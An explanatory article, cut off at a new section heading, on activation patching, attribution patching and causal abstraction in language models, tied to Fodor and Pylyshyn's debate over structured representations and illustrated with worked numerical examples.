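# Activation patching and circuit analysis as evidence for structured representations in language models

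## What it means for a language model to have structured representations

Activation patching and circuit analysis are methods for finding out how a trained neural network produces its output. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one text into a run on another and measures how the output changes. In circuit analysis, a researcher tries to isolate the small set of components that carries out one behaviour. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers apply both to language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and are used in systems such as ChatGPT.

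Some of this work bears on an old dispute in cognitive science over whether neural networks encode structure and compute with it. Sentences, sums and computer programs have structure, in that it matters who chased whom, which number comes after the minus sign, and which value the variable x holds. Logic and linguistics describe such structure with symbols in fixed positions, but a neural network contains long lists of numbers and nothing that looks like a symbol.

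### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Given the prompt "Cats chase dogs. The animals that run away are the", a competent model should continue with "dogs".

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Rare words often break into several tokens, but suppose here that each word is one token and so is the full stop, for eleven in total. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers like because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a table with a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The model looks up the eleven tokens' vectors in this table. Each vector starts a residual stream, a running sum at one token position to which every later component adds its output.

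GPT-2 small then applies twelve layers in turn, and each layer contains twelve attention heads and one MLP layer. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. At each position the head computes a "query" from the vector there, and it computes a "key" from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight that position receives, and the weights add up to one. What the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is

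$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the weight on that position, and $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. The condition $j \le i$ means that information only flows forward through the text. A head working at the final "the" might put 0.9 of its weight on "dogs" and so carry the identity of that word to the place where the model needs it.

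The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula (the softmax) turns logits into probabilities, and under it the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

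$$\frac{p(\text{dogs})}{p(\text{cats})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{dogs}) - \text{logit}(\text{cats})}$$

The logit difference between two tokens is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favours one over the other. If the logit for "dogs" is 3 higher than the logit for "cats", "dogs" is about twenty times as likely. An activation is any intermediate vector that the model computes at a given layer and position.

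The prompt "Cats chase dogs. The animals that run away are the" should be completed with "dogs", and "Dogs chase cats. The animals that run away are the" with "cats". Apart from capitalization, the two prompts contain the same words, so the model looks up the same vectors for them. Somewhere between the embedding table and the logits, it has to represent which animal does the chasing. Word position provides part of this information. The original transformer added a vector for each position to the input, but some newer models don't. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, position only adjusts the queries and keys and contributes nothing directly to the residual stream. Position also doesn't reliably show who did what. In "It is dogs that cats chase", the dogs come first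 but are still the ones that run away.

### Concepts as directions, and the binding problem

Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept a network can represent has its own direction in the space of activations. The network encodes several concepts at once by adding their vectors. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], so the encoding of "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Some versions of the hypothesis first multiply each concept's vector by a weight that represents how strongly the concept is present.

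The hypothesis has experimental support. In one case that McCoy and colleagues recount, researchers found a component of a model's vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it the model fixated on the bridge. Trouble starts when arrangement matters. Addition gives the same total in any order, so

$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats})$$

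and "cats chase dogs" gets the same code as "dogs chase cats". The same failure would merge 4 − 7 with 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" with "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists know this as the binding problem: how can a network, whether a brain or an artificial one, tie each piece of information to the place where it belongs?

The problem does not arise in quite this form in a transformer, because "cats" and "dogs" have separate residual streams, which the model need not add together immediately. But the head at the final "the" can select the right animal only if the vectors at "cats" and "dogs" mark which is the chaser and which is the chased. When a single vector does summarize a whole clause, as the vector at a full stop may, a plain sum fails as described above.

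A representation has compositional structure when it consists of parts in an arrangement and the whole depends on both. The parts are called fillers, and the places in the arrangement are called roles. In "cats chase dogs", *cats* fills the role of subject and *dogs* the role of object. In the fraction 3/7, the number 3 fills the role of numerator. Binding links a filler to its role. In programming, variable binding links a value to a name. After the lines `x = 4` and `y = 9`, a system that can answer "what is x?" has linked the value 4 to the name x and must keep it separate from the 9.

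The simplest way to bind words to roles would be to give every pair its own vector, one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, and then add these vectors. This would solve the order problem. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because the number of concepts grows with every combination of word and position. Representing 10,000 nouns in five roles would take 50,000 separate vectors, whereas a model with a general way to combine nouns and roles would need only 10,000 noun vectors and five role vectors. (One such way, the tensor product representation, multiplies the word's vector with the role's.) A deeper objection is that if cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated vectors, having one doesn't help a system with the other.

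### Systematicity and the 1988 argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of gap to argue against connectionism as a theory of the mind. Connectionists modelled thought with neural networks made of simple connected units. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with them that minds contain states that represent the world, but disagreed about whether those states have parts.

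On the view Fodor and Pylyshyn called Classical, mental representations literally have parts, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary", and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a general rule to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" linked to a node labelled "A". Although the label "A and B" looks complex, the node has no parts, and the machine would run identically with any other label on it.

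The argument starts from the observation that English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. But a traveller who memorizes a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because he learns each phrase as a separate item. Thought is also systematic, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.

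Constituent structure explains why anyone who can think *aRb* (a stands in relation R to b) can also think *bRa*. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts under the same rules of combination, anyone who can form one can form the other. This requires each part to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called the principle of compositionality. (Idioms are the exception, because knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much with "kicked the bucket".) If thoughts were unstructured nodes, having both abilities would be a coincidence. A designer could build a network with a node for *aRb* and none for *bRa*, or one that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn called minds with such arbitrary gaps "punctate" and held that none exist. They concluded that minds have structured representations, which a theory with only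 nodes and links omits.

Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated two ways around the conclusion. A connectionist might use features such as John-subject and Mary-object, which are the single-pair vectors of the previous section. They replied that a set containing John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient does not determine whom John loves, and that features specific enough to determine this would have to be about as numerous as the sentences of the language. A connectionist might also stipulate that every network with an *aRb* node has a *bRa* node. They answered that this restates the fact without giving the mechanism that makes it true.

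The factual premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is easiest to check for adult speakers, but they extended it to animals without language. They granted that this was an empirical question but considered the premise about as secure as any in the field. They thought it would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. To meet the argument, a theory must also explain why minds are systematic, and systematic behaviour alone doesn't do that. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A system that uses a lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly and so behaves systematically, but the table doesn't explain why every mind that speaks the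 language should have exactly those four sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone could contrive a symbolic system with gaps by adding a rule that only *a* may come first. They reply that such a system needs the extra rule, while symbols give systematicity by default. How convincing a reader finds the 1988 argument depends a good deal on whether "by default" seems enough of an explanation.

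### Three positions on symbols and networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a Classical system, much as electronic circuits implement a program. They thought connectionism was best understood as a theory of that implementation. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the result as a dilemma: connectionist models either merely associate unstructured items and explain little of cognition, or process complex representations and offer nothing new at the level of cognition.

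Out of this dispute came three positions, which McCoy and colleagues set side by side. Eliminativism holds that symbols can drop out of the theory. In the summary of Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, it would replace talk of symbol manipulation with descriptions of interconnected nodes. An eliminativist can grant that "subject" and "object" roughly describe what a network does, and still deny that anything inside it corresponds to them. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used the same word for another view, one that dispenses with mental representation altogether.)

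Implementationalism holds that a network can match the abilities of a symbol system only by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold this view, and McCoy and colleagues count Marcus as an implementationalist too. Marcus's evidence is that people easily extend rules to things they have never encountered. For example, anyone told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" will infer "frum".

Limitivism lies in between. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice, so symbols are a real part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues, who include Paul Smolensky, favour this view and trace it to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which placed the meaningful units of a network below the level of the concepts that people consciously use. They leave open which limit is at issue, and list the amount of training, the size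 of the network and the precision of its arithmetic among the candidates.

Limitivism and implementationalism are hard to tell apart by experiment. Suppose a symbolic description predicts a model's behaviour nine times out of ten. A limitivist will take the tenth case as a sign that the symbols are only approximate. An implementationalist can reply that the competence is exact but limited memory spoils the performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this argument about sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which English grammar allows but hardly anyone can follow. An error rate alone does not decide between the two views, but it would help to know whether the errors arise in the representation itself or in later steps that work on it.

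### Decodable, used, and responsible for behaviour

The question of whether a language model represents structure combines three questions that can have different answers. Can an observer decode the structure from an activation? Does the model use the structure to compute its output? Does the model behave systematically because of it?

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To test whether a model encodes grammatical role, a researcher runs the model on several thousand sentences that contain the word "dogs", saves the vector $x$ at that word from one layer, and labels each vector "subject" or "object". Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. If this rule also sorts vectors from new sentences correctly, the role is decodable. Researchers keep probes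 simple because a powerful classifier could work out the grammar itself from raw facts about which words occur where, and its success would then be little evidence about what the model encodes.

A linear probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both equal +1 when "dogs" is the object and −1 when it is the subject, and the rest of the model computes the logit difference between "dogs" and "cats" as $4x_1$. A probe that reads only $x_2$ scores 100%, but changing $x_2$ from +1 to −1 has no effect on the output, while changing $x_1$ in the same way moves the logit difference from 4 to −4. Probing can't show which number the model uses, because the two are equal on every input, so a researcher has to intervene on the activation. The same problem can arise in real models because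 components add to the residual stream. What an early layer writes there for one purpose can stay to the end, where a probe can read it whether or not any later component depends on it.

Under Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a machine that contains symbolic expressions is a Classical system only if its operation depends on the structure of those expressions. Researchers can test this condition in a language model with activation patching, which changes an activation and measures the effect.

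Use does not guarantee systematic behaviour either. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that most tests that claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn measure behaviour, although the 1988 argument concerned representations. The behaviour at stake is compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts: someone who knows "purple" and "walrus" understands "purple walrus" on first hearing. Following a 1994 scheme by Robert Hadley, Vegner and colleagues grade it by how new the combination is:

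- Weak systematicity covers new sentences in which every word stands in a syntactic position it has already occupied in training. A system that has met "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should handle "Mary loves John".
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, as long as the words in the clause have appeared in the same positions in simple sentences.
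- Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training, and Hadley considered it the closest to what people do.

A network can have compositional representations and still fail at the strong level. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop well-structured representations only for the combinations it was trained on. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that stores one vector per word in a table. The vector for *king* minus *man* plus *woman* came out close to the vector for *queen*, though later work has questioned this result. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would never have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the rest of the table. They leave to future work whether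 something similar happens in transformers. Vegner and colleagues add that a model can also fail when one part holds systematic representations but an unsystematic part stands between it and the output.

Good behaviour can come from something other than structured representations. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which animals see two items that are alike, such as two red shapes, and must then pick the pair that shows the same relation. Psychologists took success as evidence that an animal grasps "same" and "different", until further experiments showed that some species solved the task by responding to how much variety the set contained. If a language model behaved systematically on a test that ruled out such shortcuts, and its representations had no systematic structure, that would in their view overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Behavioural tests alone could not establish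 this, because the claim is partly about the model's internal representations.

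## How activation patching works

Copying an activation from one run into another takes a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the two texts and interpreting the result.

### Where the method came from

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this analysis to language models, treating individual neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

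One study examined gender bias, mostly in GPT-2. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave that component the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its value for "nurse". Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network. Researchers can make these comparisons on a single prompt because they can rerun the network as often as necessary, whereas a patient in a drug trial either takes the drug or doesn't.

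In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used the same swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used it to find where a model looks up facts, and called it causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, giving the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restored single vectors from the run without noise. Restoring the most influential vector at the last token of the name brought the average probability of the right answer back to 19.5%.

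### Three runs and a recovery score

In this example, the base prompt is "Dogs chase cats. The animals that run away are the", and the source prompt is the same except that it begins "Cats chase dogs". The logit difference is again the logit of "dogs" minus the logit of "cats".

1. In the source run, the model processes the source prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the base run, the model processes the base prompt and the researcher records the logit difference.
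3. In the patched run, the model processes the base prompt again. At one layer and token position, the researcher overwrites the vector with the one from the same place in the source run. The model then computes everything that follows as usual.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

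Here are some invented numbers. If the logit difference is −1 in the base run, 3 in the source run and 2 in the patched run, then

$$R = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it moved the answer as far as replacing the whole prompt would. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1 if a patch pushes the output the wrong way or too far.

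A high score shows that the vector carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that later layers use that information, but not what the information is. The vector might encode that dogs are the ones being chased, or only that the next word is "dogs".

Researchers usually repeat the patch for every layer and position. For an eleven-token prompt in GPT-2 small, this takes 132 patched runs. Some scores in the resulting grid follow from the design of transformers rather than from what the model has learned. Patching the final position after the last layer always gives a score of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Patching the final "the" before the first layer gives 0, because both prompts have the same token there. The informative scores are those that show where the influence moves from the animal words to the final position.

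A single patch can also create a combination that neither prompt contains. If a researcher patches only the first token's vector before the first layer, the model in effect processes "Cats chase cats".

### Prompts, metrics and replacement values

The two prompts should differ in one property and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. Meeting these conditions doesn't always isolate what a patch transfers. In the cats-and-dogs pair, the roles and the answer change together, so a patch that transfers either one scores well.

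Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, designed their prompts to distinguish a vector that encodes the answer from one that encodes whether a condition holds. Their base prompt contains the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples, and a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". One source prompt swaps the two outputs in the rule but keeps the condition true, so the answer is "cat". Another swaps the outputs and also uses a number that fails the condition, so the answer is "dog" again. If the patched vector encodes the answer, only the first source prompt should change the output. If it encodes whether the condition holds, only the second should.

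In Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, patches at the last token in layers 20 to 22 transferred the source prompt's condition, not its answer word. A source prompt whose own answer was "dog" changed the base answer from "dog" to "cat" in at least 97% of cases, while one whose answer was "cat" had no effect. From layer 23 on, the pattern reversed and patches transferred the answer word. An ordinary pair of prompts would have given high scores in both ranges of layers.

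The recovery score also depends on the choice of metric. In the invented example, the share of the two words' combined probability that goes to "dogs" is 27% in the base run, 95% in the source run and 88% in the patched run, which gives a recovery score of 0.9. The same patch scores 0.75 on the logit scale, and 1 if the metric is whether the top answer changed. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so they make a strong but incomplete patch look more complete than it is. Causal tracing studies often use probabilities anyway. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)*, which applies the method to models that fill in masked words, reports the recovered share of the right answer's probability as a percentage. It also restores several neighbouring layers at once when it traces parts of a layer, because a single layer contributes too little to detect.

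A patch that wrecks the model's output can change the answer by accident, so Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a changed answer as a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together still held at least 30% of the probability. Under that condition, inserting a random vector of matching size flipped the answer in about 2% of cases.

A researcher must also choose what replaces the original activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) lists zeros, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from another prompt as common options. Another is the random noise used by Meng and colleagues. Chan and colleagues, whom Conmy's team cite, objected that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could reach on real text. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the choice can change which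 circuit a study reports.

Setting an activation to zero can make it appear to carry more information about the input than it does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that predicts Python code and found an attention query that seemed to be the same on every input. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's prediction error by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per token, while setting it to zero raised the error by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as much. Most of the increase from zeroing therefore came from removing the query's usual value, not from losing information about the input.

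### Restoring and damaging

Causal tracing puts an activation from a clean run into a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse, and the two experiments can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why using an example with three components, A, B and C, where A and B feed into C and only C feeds into the output.

Suppose C is active only if both A and B are (an AND), and all three are inactive in a damaged run. Restoring A alone leaves C inactive because B is still inactive, but damaging A alone in a healthy run makes C inactive. Now suppose C needs only one of the two (an OR). Restoring A in the damaged run is enough to activate C, while damaging A in the healthy run has no effect on C because B keeps it active.

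| Wiring | Restore one component in a damaged run | Damage one component in a healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | only C has an effect | A, B and C each have an effect |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C each have an effect | only C has an effect |

Researchers often call restoring "denoising" and damaging "noising". Makou and colleagues describe damaging as a test of whether a component is necessary and restoring as a test of whether it is sufficient. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND wiring, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR wiring. A null result from only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

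A transformer could plausibly contain both OR and AND wiring. Two heads that each copy "dogs" to the final position form an OR, so damaging either one alone has little effect. In some models, later layers compensate for damage, which also makes the measured change small. A head that matches a query against a key resembles an AND, since it needs both. Patching components two at a time would expose many of these cases, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs, and testing pairs could miss circuits with three or more redundant heads.

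When both prompts are ordinary sentences, neither run is corrupted. Patching activations from "Cats chase dogs" into "Dogs chase cats" removes support for one answer and adds support for the other. Patching in both directions, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did, still helps because a component may matter for only one of the answers.

### What patching misses, and mean ablation

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, swapping it changes nothing, however important the component is. Activation patching therefore can't detect computation that the two prompts share.

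Gao and colleagues encountered this with a task about Python variables. A variable starts as either a set, `set()`, or an empty string, `""`, and later in the program the model has to continue the variable's name with `.add` or `+=` accordingly. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the starting value, and the variable's name changes from pair to pair.

To answer correctly, a model has to find the line that defined the variable. Gao and colleagues traced how one of their models does this in a version of the task where the variable is always called `current`. A head in layer 4 copies the name onto the `set()` or `""` token, and a head in layer 6 matches that copy against the name at the end of the prompt and fetches the type. Patching between the two prompts of a pair can find the part that carries the type but not the part that copies the name, because the name is the same in both prompts.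 The copying step matters most for studying how models bind variables to values. In early experiments, they found that activation patching made it much easier to get good scores, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

The cats-and-dogs pair has the same limitation. Both prompts ask which animals run away, so patching between them doesn't show how the model gets from "run away" to the animals being chased. A researcher would need another pair in which the question differs, for instance with "give chase" in place of "run away".

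Gao and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which freezes a component at its average activation over a large body of text. The average blends many variable names, so a frozen component can't pass on any particular one. This reveals which components copy the name. They froze everything outside a proposed circuit and checked that the model could still do the task. Then they froze only the circuit and checked that performance collapsed.

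Mean ablation can set an activation to a value the model never encounters. For example, if an activation is always +1 for objects and −1 for subjects, and both are equally common, its average is 0. Chan and colleagues also warned that using an average can shift measured performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model relies on. Gao and colleagues reply that an unrealistic value should hurt performance far more often than it helps, so these errors should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. That seems plausible for a circuit that performs well, but it isn't guaranteed. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test from Chan and colleagues, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value that occurs in real data. It also requires that activations with supposedly the same meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to satisfy and say that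 their circuits don't fully pass it.

### Patching a single path

Patching an attention head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes this for only one later component, so it tests a single connection.

This works because the residual stream is a sum, a property that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, single out as critical for this kind of analysis. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the input to component B is the token embedding $e$ plus the outputs $o_k$ of all earlier components:

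$$x_B = e + \sum_k o_k$$

To patch only the path from A to B, a researcher gives B the input

$$x_B + (o_A^{\text{source}} - o_A^{\text{base}})$$

and leaves the input of every other component alone. B's new output then flows onward as usual.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching head A gives a recovery score of 0.6. We can't tell from this score alone which later components A acts through. If patching only the path from A to a later head B gives 0.55, and patching the direct path from A to the logits gives 0.02, then A works almost entirely through B.

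Conmy and colleagues describe how researchers use such tests to extract a circuit. The researchers start at the output, find the incoming connections that matter, then do the same for the components those connections come from. The ACDC algorithm automates this search. GPT-2 small has 11,611 connections to test, including those from the embedding and those to the logits.

Testing a circuit by component after searching for it by connection can inflate its score, because the test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues measured this effect in circuits extracted from five Pythia models, a family of open research models, on a copying task in which the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". Keeping all outgoing connections raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. A circuit that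 looks nearly perfect when tested by component may therefore depend heavily on connections that the search discarded.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching needs one run per component or connection, for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus.

Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one activation $a$, with everything else in the base run fixed, and let $\delta$ be the source activation minus the base activation. The true effect of the patch is $M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. If $M$ were a straight line, this would equal its slope times the size of the change, so the estimate is

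$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, produces the gradients for all components at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass replace thousands of patched runs.

The estimate fails where $M$ bends. Suppose, to make up an example, that a component affects the output through the S-shaped curve

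$$M(a) = \frac{4}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Curves of this shape occur in attention, where weights level off near 0 and 1. If the base activation is 4 and the source activation is −2, then $\delta = -6$, and the patch lowers $M$ from 3.93 to 0.48, a true effect of −3.45. But the curve is nearly flat at $a = 4$, with a slope of only 0.07, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.42. This makes the component look about eight times less important than it is, because the estimate uses only the slope at the base activation.

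Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Their correction adds this quadratic term to the estimate, at the cost of one more backward pass. In the invented example it moves the estimate from −0.42 to −1.65, which is better but still less than half the true effect. Taking the change in three steps of −2, and recomputing slope and curvature at each, gives −3.76.

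The relevant curvature is that of the network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the component's own activation function, which some earlier fixes used. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

The error was measured on the five components with the largest true effect in each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name tasks, the model picks which of two people receives something, and in the fact tasks it completes a factual statement.

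| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On the names task, the multi-step correction works well in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the activation changes are so large that the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the facts task, errors stay above 40% with every method, so a ranking of components on such a task still needs to be confirmed with exact patches.

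Errors of this size can change which components a circuit includes. On the names task, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect 4.4-fold. The correction moved it to 12th.

To decide which estimates to distrust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the original estimate. A large ratio is a warning, and in the invented example it is 1.23/0.42, or about 2.9. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The ratio is still useful for deciding where to run exact patches.

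Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly, compute the median error of the attribution patching estimates in that sample, and add it to all the estimates they haven't checked. This helps because many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single components don't make a circuit faithful when a researcher intervenes on all of its components together.

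### Testing a whole algorithm

A recovery score can show that something at a location affects the model's output. Causal abstraction tests the stricter claim that the location plays the role of a particular variable in a particular algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with the answer 15. In the algorithm, replacing S with its value from the source input gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location holds S, patching it should make the network output 12 as well. Neither input has 12 as its answer, so a patch that merely carried over the source answer would fail the test.

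One pair of inputs isn't enough to show that the location stores x + y, because a location that stored y + z would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6). With (2, 4, 9) as the source input, a location storing x + y would give 9, and one storing y + z would give 14. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs, which for three single digits means a million ordered pairs. If they agree, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

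Trained networks rarely agree perfectly with a simple algorithm, so researchers usually measure agreement by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This measure needs a baseline because a patch that does nothing can still get some pairs right. For a variable with two equally likely values, half of all random pairs share the same value, and such a patch gets those right as long as the network's own answers are right.

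Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences combine quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The algorithm under test compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, following their grammatical tree. A network based on BERT, a transformer from Google, got 88% of new examples right, while one based on an older design, the LSTM, got 46%. Swapping activations showed that the BERT network partly implemented the algorithm and that the LSTM network did not. This was early evidence that a trained transformer can compute with compositional structure.

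In that study each variable corresponded to a whole vector. A network may instead store a variable along one direction of a vector and use the remaining directions for other things. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the patched vector is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + QQ^{\mathsf T}(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

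In an example with invented numbers, the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the base vector is (1, 2) and the source vector is (3, −1). The base vector's component along this direction is 2.2, and the source vector's is 1.0. The patch shifts the base vector by −1.2 along the direction, to (0.28, 1.04), so that its component matches the source's. Its component in the perpendicular direction stays at 0.4. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, fit this into the theory by converting activations reversibly into new coordinates, making the swap there and converting back.

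Distributed alignment search learns the directions. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a variable in it, a location in the network and a number of directions, then prepares pairs of inputs with the output that the algorithm predicts for each swap. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ until patching along its directions produces those outputs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange accuracy on held-out pairs.

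A perfect score can mislead because the learned directions may fail on other answers. Thavarasa and Sukumar used a version of the method with one to eight directions to look for where a model turns the truth of a condition into an answer. In all three models they studied, the learned directions swapped "dog" and "cat" with an interchange accuracy of 1.00, but the same directions almost never swapped "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, they also trained directions on two answer pairs together, dog/cat and block/allow. Accuracy was again 1.00 on both pairs, but at most 0.01 on "fox" and "owl".

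If the directions had encoded a general step for selecting between a rule's outputs, the particular words shouldn't have mattered. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the directions were tied to the answer tokens, at least under the probes they tried. The held-out test items used the same answer words as the training items, so they couldn't reveal this. Training can also produce directions that pass the swap test even though the unpatched model doesn't use them.

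## Attention-head circuits found in trained models

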